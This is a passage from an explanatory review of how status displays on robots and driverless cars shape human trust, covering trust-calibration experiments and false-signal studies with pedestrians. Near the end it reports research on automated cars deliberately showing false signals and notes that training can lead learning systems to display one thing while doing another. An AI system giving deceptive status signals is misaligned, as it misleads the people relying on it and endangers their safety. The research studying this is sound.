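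Wu and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, where they could predict each outcome by running a copy of the simulation. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica, and errors in either could let the robot make the wrong movement. GPT-4o can also misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, or scenes where something blocks the view.

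### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Some researchers would rather have models choose actions without reasoning in text first. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, compares driving models that reason in text before choosing an action with models that choose first and explain afterwards.

When the reasoning came first, it strongly affected navigation commands such as which way to turn. Replacing it with reasoning that didn't fit the scene cut the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken commands, from 72.14% to 11.84%. Reversing only the direction words cut the score to 16.80%. But when the model had to plot a path to a target, the mismatched reasoning raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. As with DeepThinkVLA, the text affected choices between named options more than the details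 of a movement.

Choosing the action before writing the reasoning worked slightly better than reasoning first. The navigation score was 74.50% for choosing first, 72.14% for reasoning first and 73.49% for a model with no written reasoning. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rates were 69.2% for choosing first, 67.1% for reasoning first and 62.0% with no written reasoning. Lin and colleagues infer that learning to write explanations improves a model even if the text plays no part in choosing the action.

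Reasoning first improved performance in some of their tests. It raised the navigation score of a less capable version of the model from 63.73% to 68.89%, and more concise, better organised traces raised the stronger version's score to 73.85%.

Like a lamp, an explanation written after a choice can't have caused it, so it fails the overwriting test by design. It may still match the decision, because the model has the decision as an input when it writes the explanation, but the reasons could be invented. Lin and colleagues compared the two orders by scoring the decisions, so their results don't show how often the explanations were accurate.

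Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, replace written reasoning with a set of numerical vectors that their model generates before it acts. They argue that language is too coarse for controlling movement, since one step of a written plan can cover many short bursts of action without specifying any of them. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right movements from the same vectors, which discourages vectors that only one copy can use. The average success rate on parts of tasks was 40.4% higher than that of π₀.₅, an established robot model, on one real robot and 26.3% higher on another. The vectors never become text, so a person working beside such a robot would have no written plan to read.

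## How do people set their trust by a display?

Someone working beside a robot arm can't edit its stated plan to test whether the plan controls what the arm does. They have to decide how much to trust the display based on what they have seen the robot do and what other people have told them. They often misjudge this. People have followed a robot they had just watched fail, and an apology can restore some of their trust in a robot that is no more reliable than before.

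### Trust that follows ability

Lee and See call it "misuse" when people rely on automation that can't do the job, and "disuse" when they reject capable automation. Their example of misuse is pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and didn't take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

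Trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Someone who rates their trust in a robot at 70 out of 100 when it fails half its jobs, and at 75 when it fails almost none, has poor resolution. "Specificity" is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A warehouse worker might trust a robot to stop for people but not to count boxes, and might trust it less while sunlight is shining into its sensors. Status displays are most useful for helping people adjust their trust from moment to moment.

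People base their trust on what a machine does, how it works and why its designers built it, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. A green lamp is evidence about performance. A written plan also seems to show the process, so people may trust the robot more than its record justifies, especially if the plan has little influence on how the robot moves.

People who trust automation readily can still be good at noticing when it fails. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more research.

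### What a lamp is worth

Suppose a robot that fetches parts succeeds 90% of the time. Its status lamp is green in 95% of the successes, but also in 60% of the failures. Over 1,000 jobs, the lamp would give these results:

| Lamp | Successes | Failures | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 855 | 60 | 93% |
| Red | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| Either | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The chance of success when the lamp is green comes from Bayes' rule:

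P(success | green) = (0.95 × 0.90) / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10) ≈ 0.93

The worker therefore learns almost nothing new from a green lamp. A red lamp is much more informative, although more than half of the red lamps are false alarms. A worker who takes green to mean "done" will miss 60 of the 100 failures.

Whether the lamp is worth consulting depends on how much time a missed failure wastes. Suppose a check takes one minute and prevents any loss from a failure. If each missed failure wastes five minutes, a worker loses 500 minutes over the 1,000 jobs by never checking and 1,000 by always checking. A worker who checks only when the lamp is red loses 385 minutes (85 to checks and 300 to missed failures), so the lamp saves time. If each missed failure wastes 20 minutes, checking only on red takes up 1,285 minutes, and the worker would do better to ignore the lamp and check every job. This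 lamp is useful only when a missed failure wastes between about 2 and 15 times as much time as a check takes.

A green lamp also predicts success less reliably at sites where the robot fails more often. Where the robot succeeds half the time, green raises the chance of success from 50% to 61%. A worker who learned to rely on the lamp at an easier site would overtrust it here, even though it shows green for the same share of successes and the same share of failures at both sites.

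False alarms also cause harm because people stop responding to alarms. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* describes research at MIT by Yang and Shah on this "cry wolf" effect. High-risk industries often set the alarm threshold very low to catch every critical event, and the resulting false alarms erode trust in the whole system. Yang and Shah proposed alarms that also show how likely and how urgent the problem is. On the parts robot, an amber light could distinguish weak evidence of a problem from strong evidence, provided that the software can tell the two apart.

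### Ratings, compliance and takeovers

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, or infer it from whether people comply with a robot's advice and when they take control from it. Questionnaires interrupt the task, so researchers often save them for the end. Observing compliance and takeovers doesn't interrupt the task, but a busy operator may leave a robot in charge without trusting it.

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people operate a real robot on a slalom course while doing a second task that made it hard to manage without the robot's autonomous mode. The operators could let the robot drive itself or share the steering with it, and the experimenters made the autonomous mode less reliable at chosen points. After each wrong turn, a spoken warning gave the number of errors so far and the penalty.

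In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues found that only 39 of 400 changes of mode followed a warning. Among people who did respond to warnings, those who let more of them accumulate reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more time in full autonomy (+0.42). Judging their trust by questionnaire would therefore give the opposite result to judging it by behaviour. Kaniarasu and colleagues attribute this to people being unable to separate the robot's failures from their own and settling for the easier way of driving. Similarly, a regression by Desai and colleagues tied people's trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

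The timing of a questionnaire also matters. A follow-up study, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), collected ratings while people were operating the robot. Early failures lowered trust in a way that ratings at the end of the run did not show. Trust also showed inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's performance.

### Robots that display their confidence

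The 2013 experiment also tested whether operators would share control better if the robot displayed its confidence. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that 12 people operated the robot without this feedback and 16 with it. Everyone had to follow the right path, avoid hitting objects and finish quickly, and their pay depended on how well they did.

The feedback made no difference to trust, but it improved people's decisions about when to let the robot drive. Desai and colleagues conclude that it changed those decisions independently of trust. This is a good outcome for a status display, because an operator needs to know when to take over and can learn this without changing their general opinion of the robot. However, the display also increased people's workload and made them switch modes more often.

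Yanco recommends showing feedback only when the robot is failing. Operators would then not have to monitor an indicator that usually shows no problem, but they couldn't tell whether a blank display meant that the robot was working or that the display was broken.

The finding of "no difference" in trust is weak evidence because the groups were small and differed in average age (37 and 22). A report from the same research project, published on the grants database Grantome, says that status feedback can improve trust. It also says that people trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation, which is a good reason not to treat higher trust as a success in itself.

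Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013), in *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, propose a better standard for shared control: trust should rise and fall with the robot's performance. A researcher applying it would compare trust with performance at each moment, and would count a display as successful if it lowered trust just before a failure. An average over the whole run could miss that drop in trust.

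*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* describes a way to apply this idea without a constant display. The system checks people's behavior for signs of overtrust or undertrust, then presents a "trust calibration cue" to make them reconsider. For example, it might alert an operator who leaves a robot in autonomous mode on a stretch it handles badly. This takes less of people's attention, but the system needs accurate information about how reliable the robot is on that stretch.

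### A percentage on the front of a car

Pedestrians have even less information than operators, since they may see a vehicle for only a few seconds. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for a driverless car to show pedestrians its confidence. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a dark street with no traffic lights as a car approached. The car always stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road, though nobody had told the participants that it would.

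In one version, a screen on the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%, and the car braked smoothly. In the other, the car showed its confidence level by how hesitantly it moved. To show low confidence, it slowed sharply from 11 metres per second to 2, sped up to 7 and then stopped. To show high confidence, it changed speed more gently, slowing to 4 and speeding back up to 6.

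People rated the car as safer and more trustworthy when it showed its confidence as a number, and when its confidence was high. They also found the number more intuitive, though four mistook it for the battery level and one at first thought the display was an advertisement. Seven people understood the hesitant motion as uncertainty, while others thought the car had a fault or had changed its mind.

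This doesn't show that displaying uncertainty increases trust. Every car that showed a number also braked smoothly, and every other car sped up again while someone was waiting to cross, even when it was supposed to be confident. People may have disliked the lurching. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the smoother braking may explain why a car showing 20% seemed more confident than one that hesitated. They also didn't test a car that braked smoothly without showing a number.

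The experiment also could not test calibration, because the researchers chose 90% and 20% as examples and the car stopped every time whatever the number. People's higher trust at 90% therefore had no basis in how the car behaved. The experiment does show that a number can shift people's trust, which is a reason to make sure the number is right. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) asks designers to check confidence estimates against observed accuracy.

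In interviews, 12 participants said the information about uncertainty made them feel safer, and 10 said it made them feel less safe. One would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another felt insecure even at 95%. Feeling insecure at 95% is sensible if the number means the chance that the car will stop, because nobody should accept a one-in-twenty chance of being hit to save a few seconds. But the screen didn't show what the percentage measured. It could have meant confidence that a pedestrian was there, that the pedestrian wanted to cross, or that stopping was the right decision.

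Luo and colleagues summarise two online studies of delivery robots by Cumbal and others (2025). A confidence display made the robot seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures, and participants had mixed views about whether it was useful. Luo and colleagues also cite a study by Schömbs and others in which people made decisions with a robot. Their trust in it stayed high whether its confidence was high or low.

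Luo and colleagues attribute the contrast to the stakes, since a car can kill a pedestrian and a delivery robot is unlikely to. That is plausible because, as in the lamp example, information is valuable only if it might change a decision, and people rarely have much to decide about a passing delivery robot. But the cars' lurching could also explain some of the difference.

### Following a robot that has failed

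People can also use a robot's past failures to judge how far to trust it, but they don't always do so. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) varied how well a robot guided people in a navigation task and found that trust fell significantly after a single failure. In the group's simulated emergencies, people who reported less trust were less likely to use the robot as a guide.

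An experiment with a physical robot had a very different result. In 2016, Robinette, Wagner and others had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room in a campus building. It guided half of them badly, for example by taking a roundabout route. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot, now brightly lit, pointed towards an exit that participants had not used, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including people who rated it poorly. Some of those who had seen it perform badly didn't rate it as a bad guide.

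Participants may have had sensible reasons to follow the robot. A poor route to a meeting room is weak evidence of whether a robot knows where the fire exits are, and people may have assumed that an emergency robot had information about the fire. In Lee and See's terms, they could have distrusted one of the robot's functions and trusted another. They also knew they were in a university experiment, so they may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe.

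People's trust was harder to justify in a smaller follow-up, where the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Only a handful of people took part, so the result shows that such overtrust can happen but not how common it is.

The experiments can't separate the effects of the smoke, the time pressure and the robot's physical presence. But people don't follow every faulty robot they meet in person. In a 2026 brain-imaging study of conversations with a humanoid, the robot's errors cut its influence on people's choices by more than half. No alarm was hurrying these people, and they could keep a choice they had already made. Overtrust is probably more likely when people are under pressure and have little else to guide them, which is when a wrong display would do the most harm.

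Many experiments on trust also use robots controlled by hidden operators. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that researchers have rarely studied how trust forms with fully autonomous robots. An autonomous robot may fail in ways that a scripted one doesn't, such as misunderstanding the same request several times, and these failures may affect people's trust differently.

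### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

The brain-imaging study, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), used Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, to test how a robot's expressiveness affects people's reactions to its errors. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each talked with one of two versions of Pepper while a hidden operator followed a script. One version gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while the other said exactly the same things but stayed still.

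Participants chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper then argued for a different one. They also ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing Pepper's critique. Pepper made no errors in the first two interactions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its advice.

Self-reported trust fell sharply for both versions of the robot. With the expressive robot, the errors also increased activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, were correlated with lower trust and less willingness to take the robot's advice. Topoglu and colleagues interpret the higher levels as a sign of vigilance, but the correlation can't show that oxytocin made anyone suspicious.

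*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. Drexel University described the result less carefully, writing that charming robots pay a "steeper price" for errors. The evidence for the whole chain from brain activity to decisions comes from exploratory analyses. In the main experiment, the errors also always came last, when people may have been tired of the robot, although a further analysis in which the order varied gave small effects in the same direction.

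Pepper was giving illogical advice, so people were right to let it influence them less. Their declining trust affected their decisions only when the robot was expressive. If that result holds up, expressiveness may have helped people act on their doubts, which is useful to anyone relying on the robot.

### Does an apology correct trust or merely raise it?

Designers often want an expressive robot to win back trust. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), using 30 students and a four-legged robot with an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task the robot delivered foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task it first succeeded and showed a glad face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

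Before the robot had done anything, participants' average trust was 65.3 out of 100. It then changed as follows:

| Moment | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After a sad face and an apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, participants regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. No group saw the robot fail without an apology, so some of the recovery may be due to time passing or to people's tendency to give a less extreme rating when asked again.

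The apology mostly improved people's view of the robot's manner. In the delivery task, ratings of its warmth rose to the high 70s, above where they had started, while ratings of its competence recovered only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This suggests people could partly separate how pleasant the robot was from how capable it was. But the two still combine in an overall trust score, and the competence ratings rose without any new evidence of competence.

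That rise was a correction only if people had overreacted to the failure. Suppose, as a rough model, that trust is an estimate of the robot's chance of success, and that a person's initial 65% carries as much weight as having seen two jobs. One success should raise the estimate to about 77%, and one failure should then lower it to about 58%. The actual ratings in the delivery task were very close to these figures, which would mean that people had adjusted sensibly and the apology then pushed their trust too high. If the initial estimate carried the weight of ten jobs, trust should have fallen only to about 62%, so people would have overreacted and the apology would have undone some of that. A trust scale isn't really a probability, so we can't use the model to tell which is true, but it shows that trust can return to its starting level without being well calibrated.

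An apology can increase people's trust without changing what Pagliarani and colleagues call the robot's trustworthiness. Like the lamp, an apology is a reason to expect success next time only if it is more common before successes than before failures. Naderi and colleagues' robot apologised after every failure because the script required it, so the apology didn't help people predict how the next job would go.

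A sad face can still be useful for reporting a failure. If a failure detector controls the face, a worker who sees it can tell that the robot has detected that the brick hasn't arrived, and can go and fetch it. An apology could also help people predict how the robot will perform if it named a specific change, such as "I have recalibrated my gripper", and the robot gave it only after recalibrating successfully.

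An experiment could test this by having two robots fail and apologise in the same words, then repairing only one of them. If people gave both the same amount of work afterwards, the apology would have raised their trust without helping them decide which robot to rely on.

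## What do people do when a display is wrong?

When a display is wrong, some people act on it at once and put themselves in danger, while most check it against what the machine is doing. The most direct evidence comes from automated vehicles. External vehicle displays, which researchers call external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), are lights, symbols or text on the outside of an automated vehicle, used to signal to people on the road. Viewers of the Spot clips could see that the robot's signals conflicted, but a pedestrian who sees a false signal on a car can compare it only with the car's movement.

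### The benefit of a true signal

Accurate displays on driverless cars encourage pedestrians to cross earlier and make most of them feel safer. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) asked 153 people online how they would cross in front of a driverless car at a zebra crossing without traffic lights. When the car had no display, 41% said they would wait for it to stop before crossing in front of it. That fell to 30% when the outside of the car showed text, a speedometer and a walking figure. The number who said they would cross immediately rose from one to 13.

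About 80% said they felt safer with the display, and 15% felt less safe. Participants only said what they would do in a written scenario, and all of them considered the car without a display first, so some may have guessed the answer the researchers hoped for. Some of the change may also not be a benefit, because the 13 people who would cross immediately would not wait for the car to slow down.

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people take part in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. The automated cars had a band of cyan light that pulsed when the car gave way. In all three roles, people felt safer with the light, trusted the cars more and found the task less demanding. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), vehicles projected their intended path onto the ground, which also raised trust. But trust dipped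 when a vehicle changed what it was doing, because people struggled to read the new projection quickly enough.

### Two false signals in 50 crossings

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when an accurate signal fails after people have learned to use it. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds, a 9-by-4-metre room with a street projected onto its walls. In each trial a car came around a corner at 30 mph (48 km/h) and approached along a single lane. Participants knew from the start that a band of white light around the car pulsed when it was giving way. The researchers had brightened the band after people in pilot tests sometimes missed it.

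For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake. For the other half, it came on one second after. Each block of 12 trials had the same mixture:

| What the car did | Light | Trials per block |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | On | 6 |
| Stopped | Off | 2 |
| Drove past | Off | 4 |

After three normal blocks, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at full speed. Nearly everyone had walked to the kerb and paused. Some set off as soon as they saw the light and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing, while others noticed in time and stepped back. About 35% of participants were on the road as the car passed. A fourth normal block followed, then a second false signal.

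After every trial, people rated their trust and the risk they felt from 1 to 10. Kaleefathullah (2020), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the ratings in full. The figures for the third and fourth blocks are averages over the trials with the light on:

| Moment | Trust, early light | Trust, late light | Risk, early light | Risk, late light |
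|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 8.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| First false signal | 1.6 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Fourth block | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Second false signal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 8.7 |

Trust recovered as soon as the light was accurate again, though not completely. The drop between the third and fourth blocks was statistically significant in the early-light group but not quite significant in the late-light group (p = 0.057).

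At the second false signal, none of the 28 people in the early-light group were on the road when the car passed, compared with five of the 25 in the late-light group. According to the thesis, those five had also been on the road the first time. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early-light group to do worse, since its members were used to a light that came on before any braking. They suggest that the early-light group learned from the first failure to wait for the car to slow, while the late-light group had less time to learn to check. Their explanation is speculative, because both groups stepped into the road later in the fourth block than in the third. The difference also depends on five people, and is significant in the paper (p = 0.019) but not in the thesis, which uses a stricter threshold of 0.01.

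The 35% leaves out seven participants. The researchers excluded anyone who was on the road in more than six of the 18 trials in which the car didn't stop, because they considered such behaviour unrealistic. Of the six described in the thesis, one crossed every time whatever the car did, one had forgotten that the car was automated, and three hesitated in the middle of the road. The sixth said he always expected an automated vehicle to stop for him, in real life as well as in the simulator. His expectation is overtrust, so excluding him removed some of the behaviour that the experiment was meant to measure. If the seven are included, the share on the road at the first false signal was between 31% and 43%, depending on what they did in that trial.

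### How much can 18 correct signals show?

Before the first failure, participants had seen the light come on 18 times in the main trials, and the car had stopped every time. Suppose the light is false with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance of seeing 18 correct signals in a row is (1 − p)¹⁸. The highest failure rate that is compatible with this record at the 95% level is the one that makes that chance 5%:

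(1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15

A light that was false 15% of the time would therefore still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing the record these people had seen. (They also saw one correct signal in practice, which lowers the limit only from 15.3% to 14.6%.)

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% by the same standard would take 299 correct signals in a row, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. A pedestrian who met ten such cars a day would need more than eight years to see that many. Pedestrians can't establish from their own experience that a display is safe to rely on, so they have to depend on testing by others.

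The participants' confidence in the light probably came mostly from what they believed before the 18 trials, so it does not simply show that they were bad at statistics. The researchers had told them what the light meant, and most people have years of experience with brake lights and traffic signals, which rarely fail. They may also have assumed, correctly, that a simulated vehicle could not hurt them.

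### Forgiveness or renewed overtrust?

In an earlier experiment, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) found an even quicker recovery (*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*). They had 18 people each make 12 crossing decisions in virtual reality. The car displayed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. For nine people, the display was wrong in the ninth trial, when the car either showed the green figure and drove on or showed the yellow hand and stopped.

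Ratings of safety, trust and confidence fell sharply in that trial and recovered in the next. Seven of the nine people hesitated when the display was wrong. The published percentages imply only one or two hesitations in total by this group in the last three trials, about the same rate as for people who never saw a fault. Afterwards, only two of the nine said the car had not behaved as they expected, and nobody told the experimenter that it had made a mistake.

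The dip in the ninth trial is better evidence of the fault's effect than the comparison between the groups. According to Holländer and colleagues' table, the group that saw the fault felt safer on average over the 12 trials (4.31 out of 5, against 3.88), so the fault is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers nonetheless attribute the significant differences in both perceived safety and confidence to the fault.

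People who quickly trust a signal again after a single fault could be sensibly treating the fault as rare, so that they don't reject a useful signal because of it. But they would need a reason to think that the fault was rare or that somebody had fixed it, and one correct signal is weak evidence of either. If one of nine signals was false, the highest failure rate compatible with the record is about 43%. After a tenth signal that is correct, it is still 39%.

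The same calculation for the Leeds experiment gives 15% before the first failure, 23% just after it and 18% at the end of the fourth block. People going only by what they had seen should therefore have ended that block a little more cautious than before the failure. The ratings moved in that direction, so some of the recovery was reasonable. But two of the 26 lit signals were false, so anyone who kept stepping out on the light alone would soon have been hit. The five people who were on the road both times had apparently not changed their behaviour enough.

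Trust ratings can't show whether people have forgiven a display or overtrust it again. Two people can both rate their trust at 7 even if only one of them now waits to see the car slow down. A researcher has to watch what they do at the next false signal. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) extended this research to people aged 65 and over, who are especially vulnerable in traffic. They concluded that signals need to match the vehicle's movement and that pedestrians need to learn how much to trust them.

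### Falling back on the car's movement

Defenders of external displays can argue that a false signal does little harm because people also watch how the car moves, and some evidence supports this. About two thirds of the Leeds participants stayed off the road at the first false signal. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated the car's speed as more important to their decisions than the light (4.7 against 4.1 out of 5). In Holländer and colleagues' study, nobody crossed when the car showed a green figure and drove on.

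That last result is weaker than it looks, because the nine people were assigned alternately to one of two kinds of fault, so only four or five saw the dangerous one. If each had a 35% chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, there would still be a 12–18% chance that none of them did. People who saw the opposite fault also waited, even though the car was standing still in front of them. They said they waited because of the yellow hand, so they were following the display.

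The trials with no light are the best test of the reply. According to Kaleefathullah, in more than 600 crossings during the first three blocks, only four people were on the road in front of an unlit car that drove past. The same people could judge an identical car at the same speed almost perfectly until a false light came on. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the analysis excluded seven people who often walked in front of unlit cars. But even if all seven had done so every time, the rate would have been about 12%, well below the lowest estimate for the false signal.

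It also takes too long to tell from the car's movement that the light is wrong. At 30 mph, a car covers 38 metres in about 2.8 seconds. If it brakes as it did in this experiment, after one second it is only 1.1 to 1.5 metres further back than a car that hasn't braked. That difference is hard to see from the kerb, and by the time it becomes obvious, someone who trusted the light may already be in the road.

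The late-light group had an extra clue that the signal was false. In their normal trials, the light came on when the car was about 31 or 21 metres away and had already been braking for a second. The false signal came on when the car was 38 metres away and had not begun to brake. Even so, this group was on the road about as often as the early-light group.

The reply also conflicts with the main benefit of these displays, which is letting people cross earlier. People can do that only if they act on the light before the car's movement confirms it. If everyone waited for confirmation, false signals would be nearly harmless, but the display would save little time. It could still reassure people who have already seen the car slow down, and that may be the safer purpose to design for.

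All of these failure experiments took place in simulators because a false signal on a real road could kill someone. People may take more risks when they know the car isn't real. Untrained pedestrians might not notice a light band at all, which would reduce both its benefits and its dangers.

There is much less evidence from the field. In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians who met a car on real roads that looked driverless because its "ghost driver" was hidden. They compared three displays, including a human face, with no display. The study shows how pedestrians behave when the danger is real, but it didn't test false signals. Robotaxi operators could check their driving logs to find out how often a display is wrong.

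### A signal meant for somebody else

A display can also mislead people when nothing is broken. Suppose a man is at the kerb and a woman is waiting at a crossing 30 metres further on. A car lights its band to show that it will stop for her. The light is accurate, but if the man thinks it is meant for him, he steps in front of a car that has barely begun to slow. For him, this is much like the false signal in Leeds. Kaleefathullah and colleagues mention this possibility and recommend teaching pedestrians that a display may be meant for someone else. That is good advice, but it doesn't help the man work out whom this car is stopping for.

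The car's movement may not help him either. Colley and colleagues point out that slowing down is ambiguous, since a car may do it to give way, as a precaution, or because its system has not determined what to do. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied this ambiguity in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?*, an experiment in which an automated car slowed either for traffic ahead or to let a pedestrian cross.

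On a road with several lanes, a car's signal can be true and reach the person it is meant for, but still mislead them about another car. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual four-lane street while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Some cars displayed instructions ("Walk" or "Stop") and others their own state ("Braking" or "Driving"). In the scenarios designed to mislead, a car in one lane gave way and signalled this while cars in the next lane kept going.

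The researchers counted people as misled if they spent less time looking at and waiting for oncoming cars than people normally did without a misleading signal. By this measure, a signal from the nearer lane misled people about the further lane in 22.5% of cases. Some people may have just judged the gap quickly, and a short look doesn't necessarily lead to a collision. Most participants worked or did research in transport, so other pedestrians might respond differently.

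Instructions misled people more often than reports of the car's state did. This makes sense because "Braking" is true or false no matter who reads it, while "Walk" is good advice only for a particular person and only if every other lane is safe. But people spent longer looking at the state messages and found them more mentally demanding, presumably because they had to work out what the car's braking meant for them.

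A car could take the other lanes into account before it signals to pedestrians. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) tested linked displays with 32 people in virtual reality. A stopped car projected a red zebra crossing onto the road if the next lane might be dangerous and a green one if both lanes were safe. People felt safer and crossed more cautiously, but the red crossing confused some of them. Linked displays can also fail in a new way, because the green crossing may be wrong if the car has inaccurate information about any other vehicle. In one scenario, which represented a system with a weak connection, the crossing stayed red even when there were gaps long enough to cross.

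Another approach is to signal less often. In *TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), the car estimated whether a pedestrian intended to cross and adapted its display accordingly. This cut unnecessary signals by 40% when the car wasn't giving way, and people made their decisions about 13% more efficiently. However, *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* notes that an unlit display may discourage people from crossing and that researchers have paid very little attention to this effect. In the Leeds study, a car with an unlit display stopped only a third of the time, so participants had good reason to wait. If the light on such a car broke, pedestrians would mostly lose time, but they could be killed if it came on when the car wasn't stopping.

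### Should a car ever signal falsely on purpose?

In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) consider whether an automated car should sometimes show a false signal for safety. They define benevolent deception as intentionally causing a false belief to benefit either the person deceived or both parties. In their example, a human driver turns left across the path of an automated car that is going straight.

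Suppose the car plans to go first and calculates that the driver will give way whatever it displays. It then shows a green arrow, its signal for giving way. A driver who believes the signal expects the car to slow down and take longer to clear the junction, so brakes harder to pass behind it. The car goes first as planned, and the two vehicles end up further apart.

Liu and colleagues modelled encounters between an automated car and a human driver as a signalling game, in which one player sends a message that may be false and the other responds to it. They applied the model to 484 interactions recorded on real roads and found 40 (8.3%) in which deception would have worked. They measured safety by the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the two paths cross and the second reaching it. In the dangerous cases, where this gap was under three seconds, deception lengthened it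 from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds if the automated car went first and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds if the human driver did.

Liu and colleagues then tested the idea with 24 drivers in virtual reality. The 12 who didn't know that the display might be false had an average gap of 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with a truthful one and 3.40 with one that followed the model and was sometimes false. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a display at all, and deception added only 0.13 seconds. Liu and colleagues emphasise that for six of these 12 drivers the gap grew from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 with the sometimes false one. The group averages imply that for the other six it shrank from about 3.6 seconds to 3.2. Because half the drivers did better and half did worse, the safety gain from deception may well be due to chance.

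The researchers warned the other 12 drivers that the display might be false. These drivers rated their trust at about 5 out of 10, compared with about 8 among unwarned drivers, and rated it nearly as low when every signal was true. The two vehicles also took longer to get through the junction than with no display. The warning did make drivers more careful, and they left a larger gap than unwarned drivers when the display was truthful.

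The warned group is the better guide to a real policy, because regulators would have to approve deceptive signals, journalists would report them, and drivers would soon know that any green arrow might be false. Drivers would then trust honest signals less in every interaction, while the deception would help in at most about one interaction in twelve. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that long-term trust is a problem but suggest that other measures might solve it.

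The method also depends on a model that predicts what the driver will do, and its predictions were 83.3% accurate on the recorded interactions. If the model wrongly predicts that a driver will wait, the driver may believe the green arrow and turn left in front of a car that is not planning to stop.

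## Can a learning system come to show one thing and do another?

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, engineers wrote the model that decided when a car should display a false arrow, but a learning system could start giving false signals without anyone planning it. Training has produced this behavior in simulated robots and language models, although nobody seems to have documented it in a deployed robot.

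A learning system adjusts its parameters to raise a score, usually called its reward. If the system also controls a status light or writes messages about what the robot is doing, training can change those displays as well as the robot's movements. A display can then stop matching the robot's actions in two ways. The two can drift apart because nothing in training ties them together. Training can also favor a false display if the reward depends on how observers react and they react better to the false display than to a true one.

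### Drift

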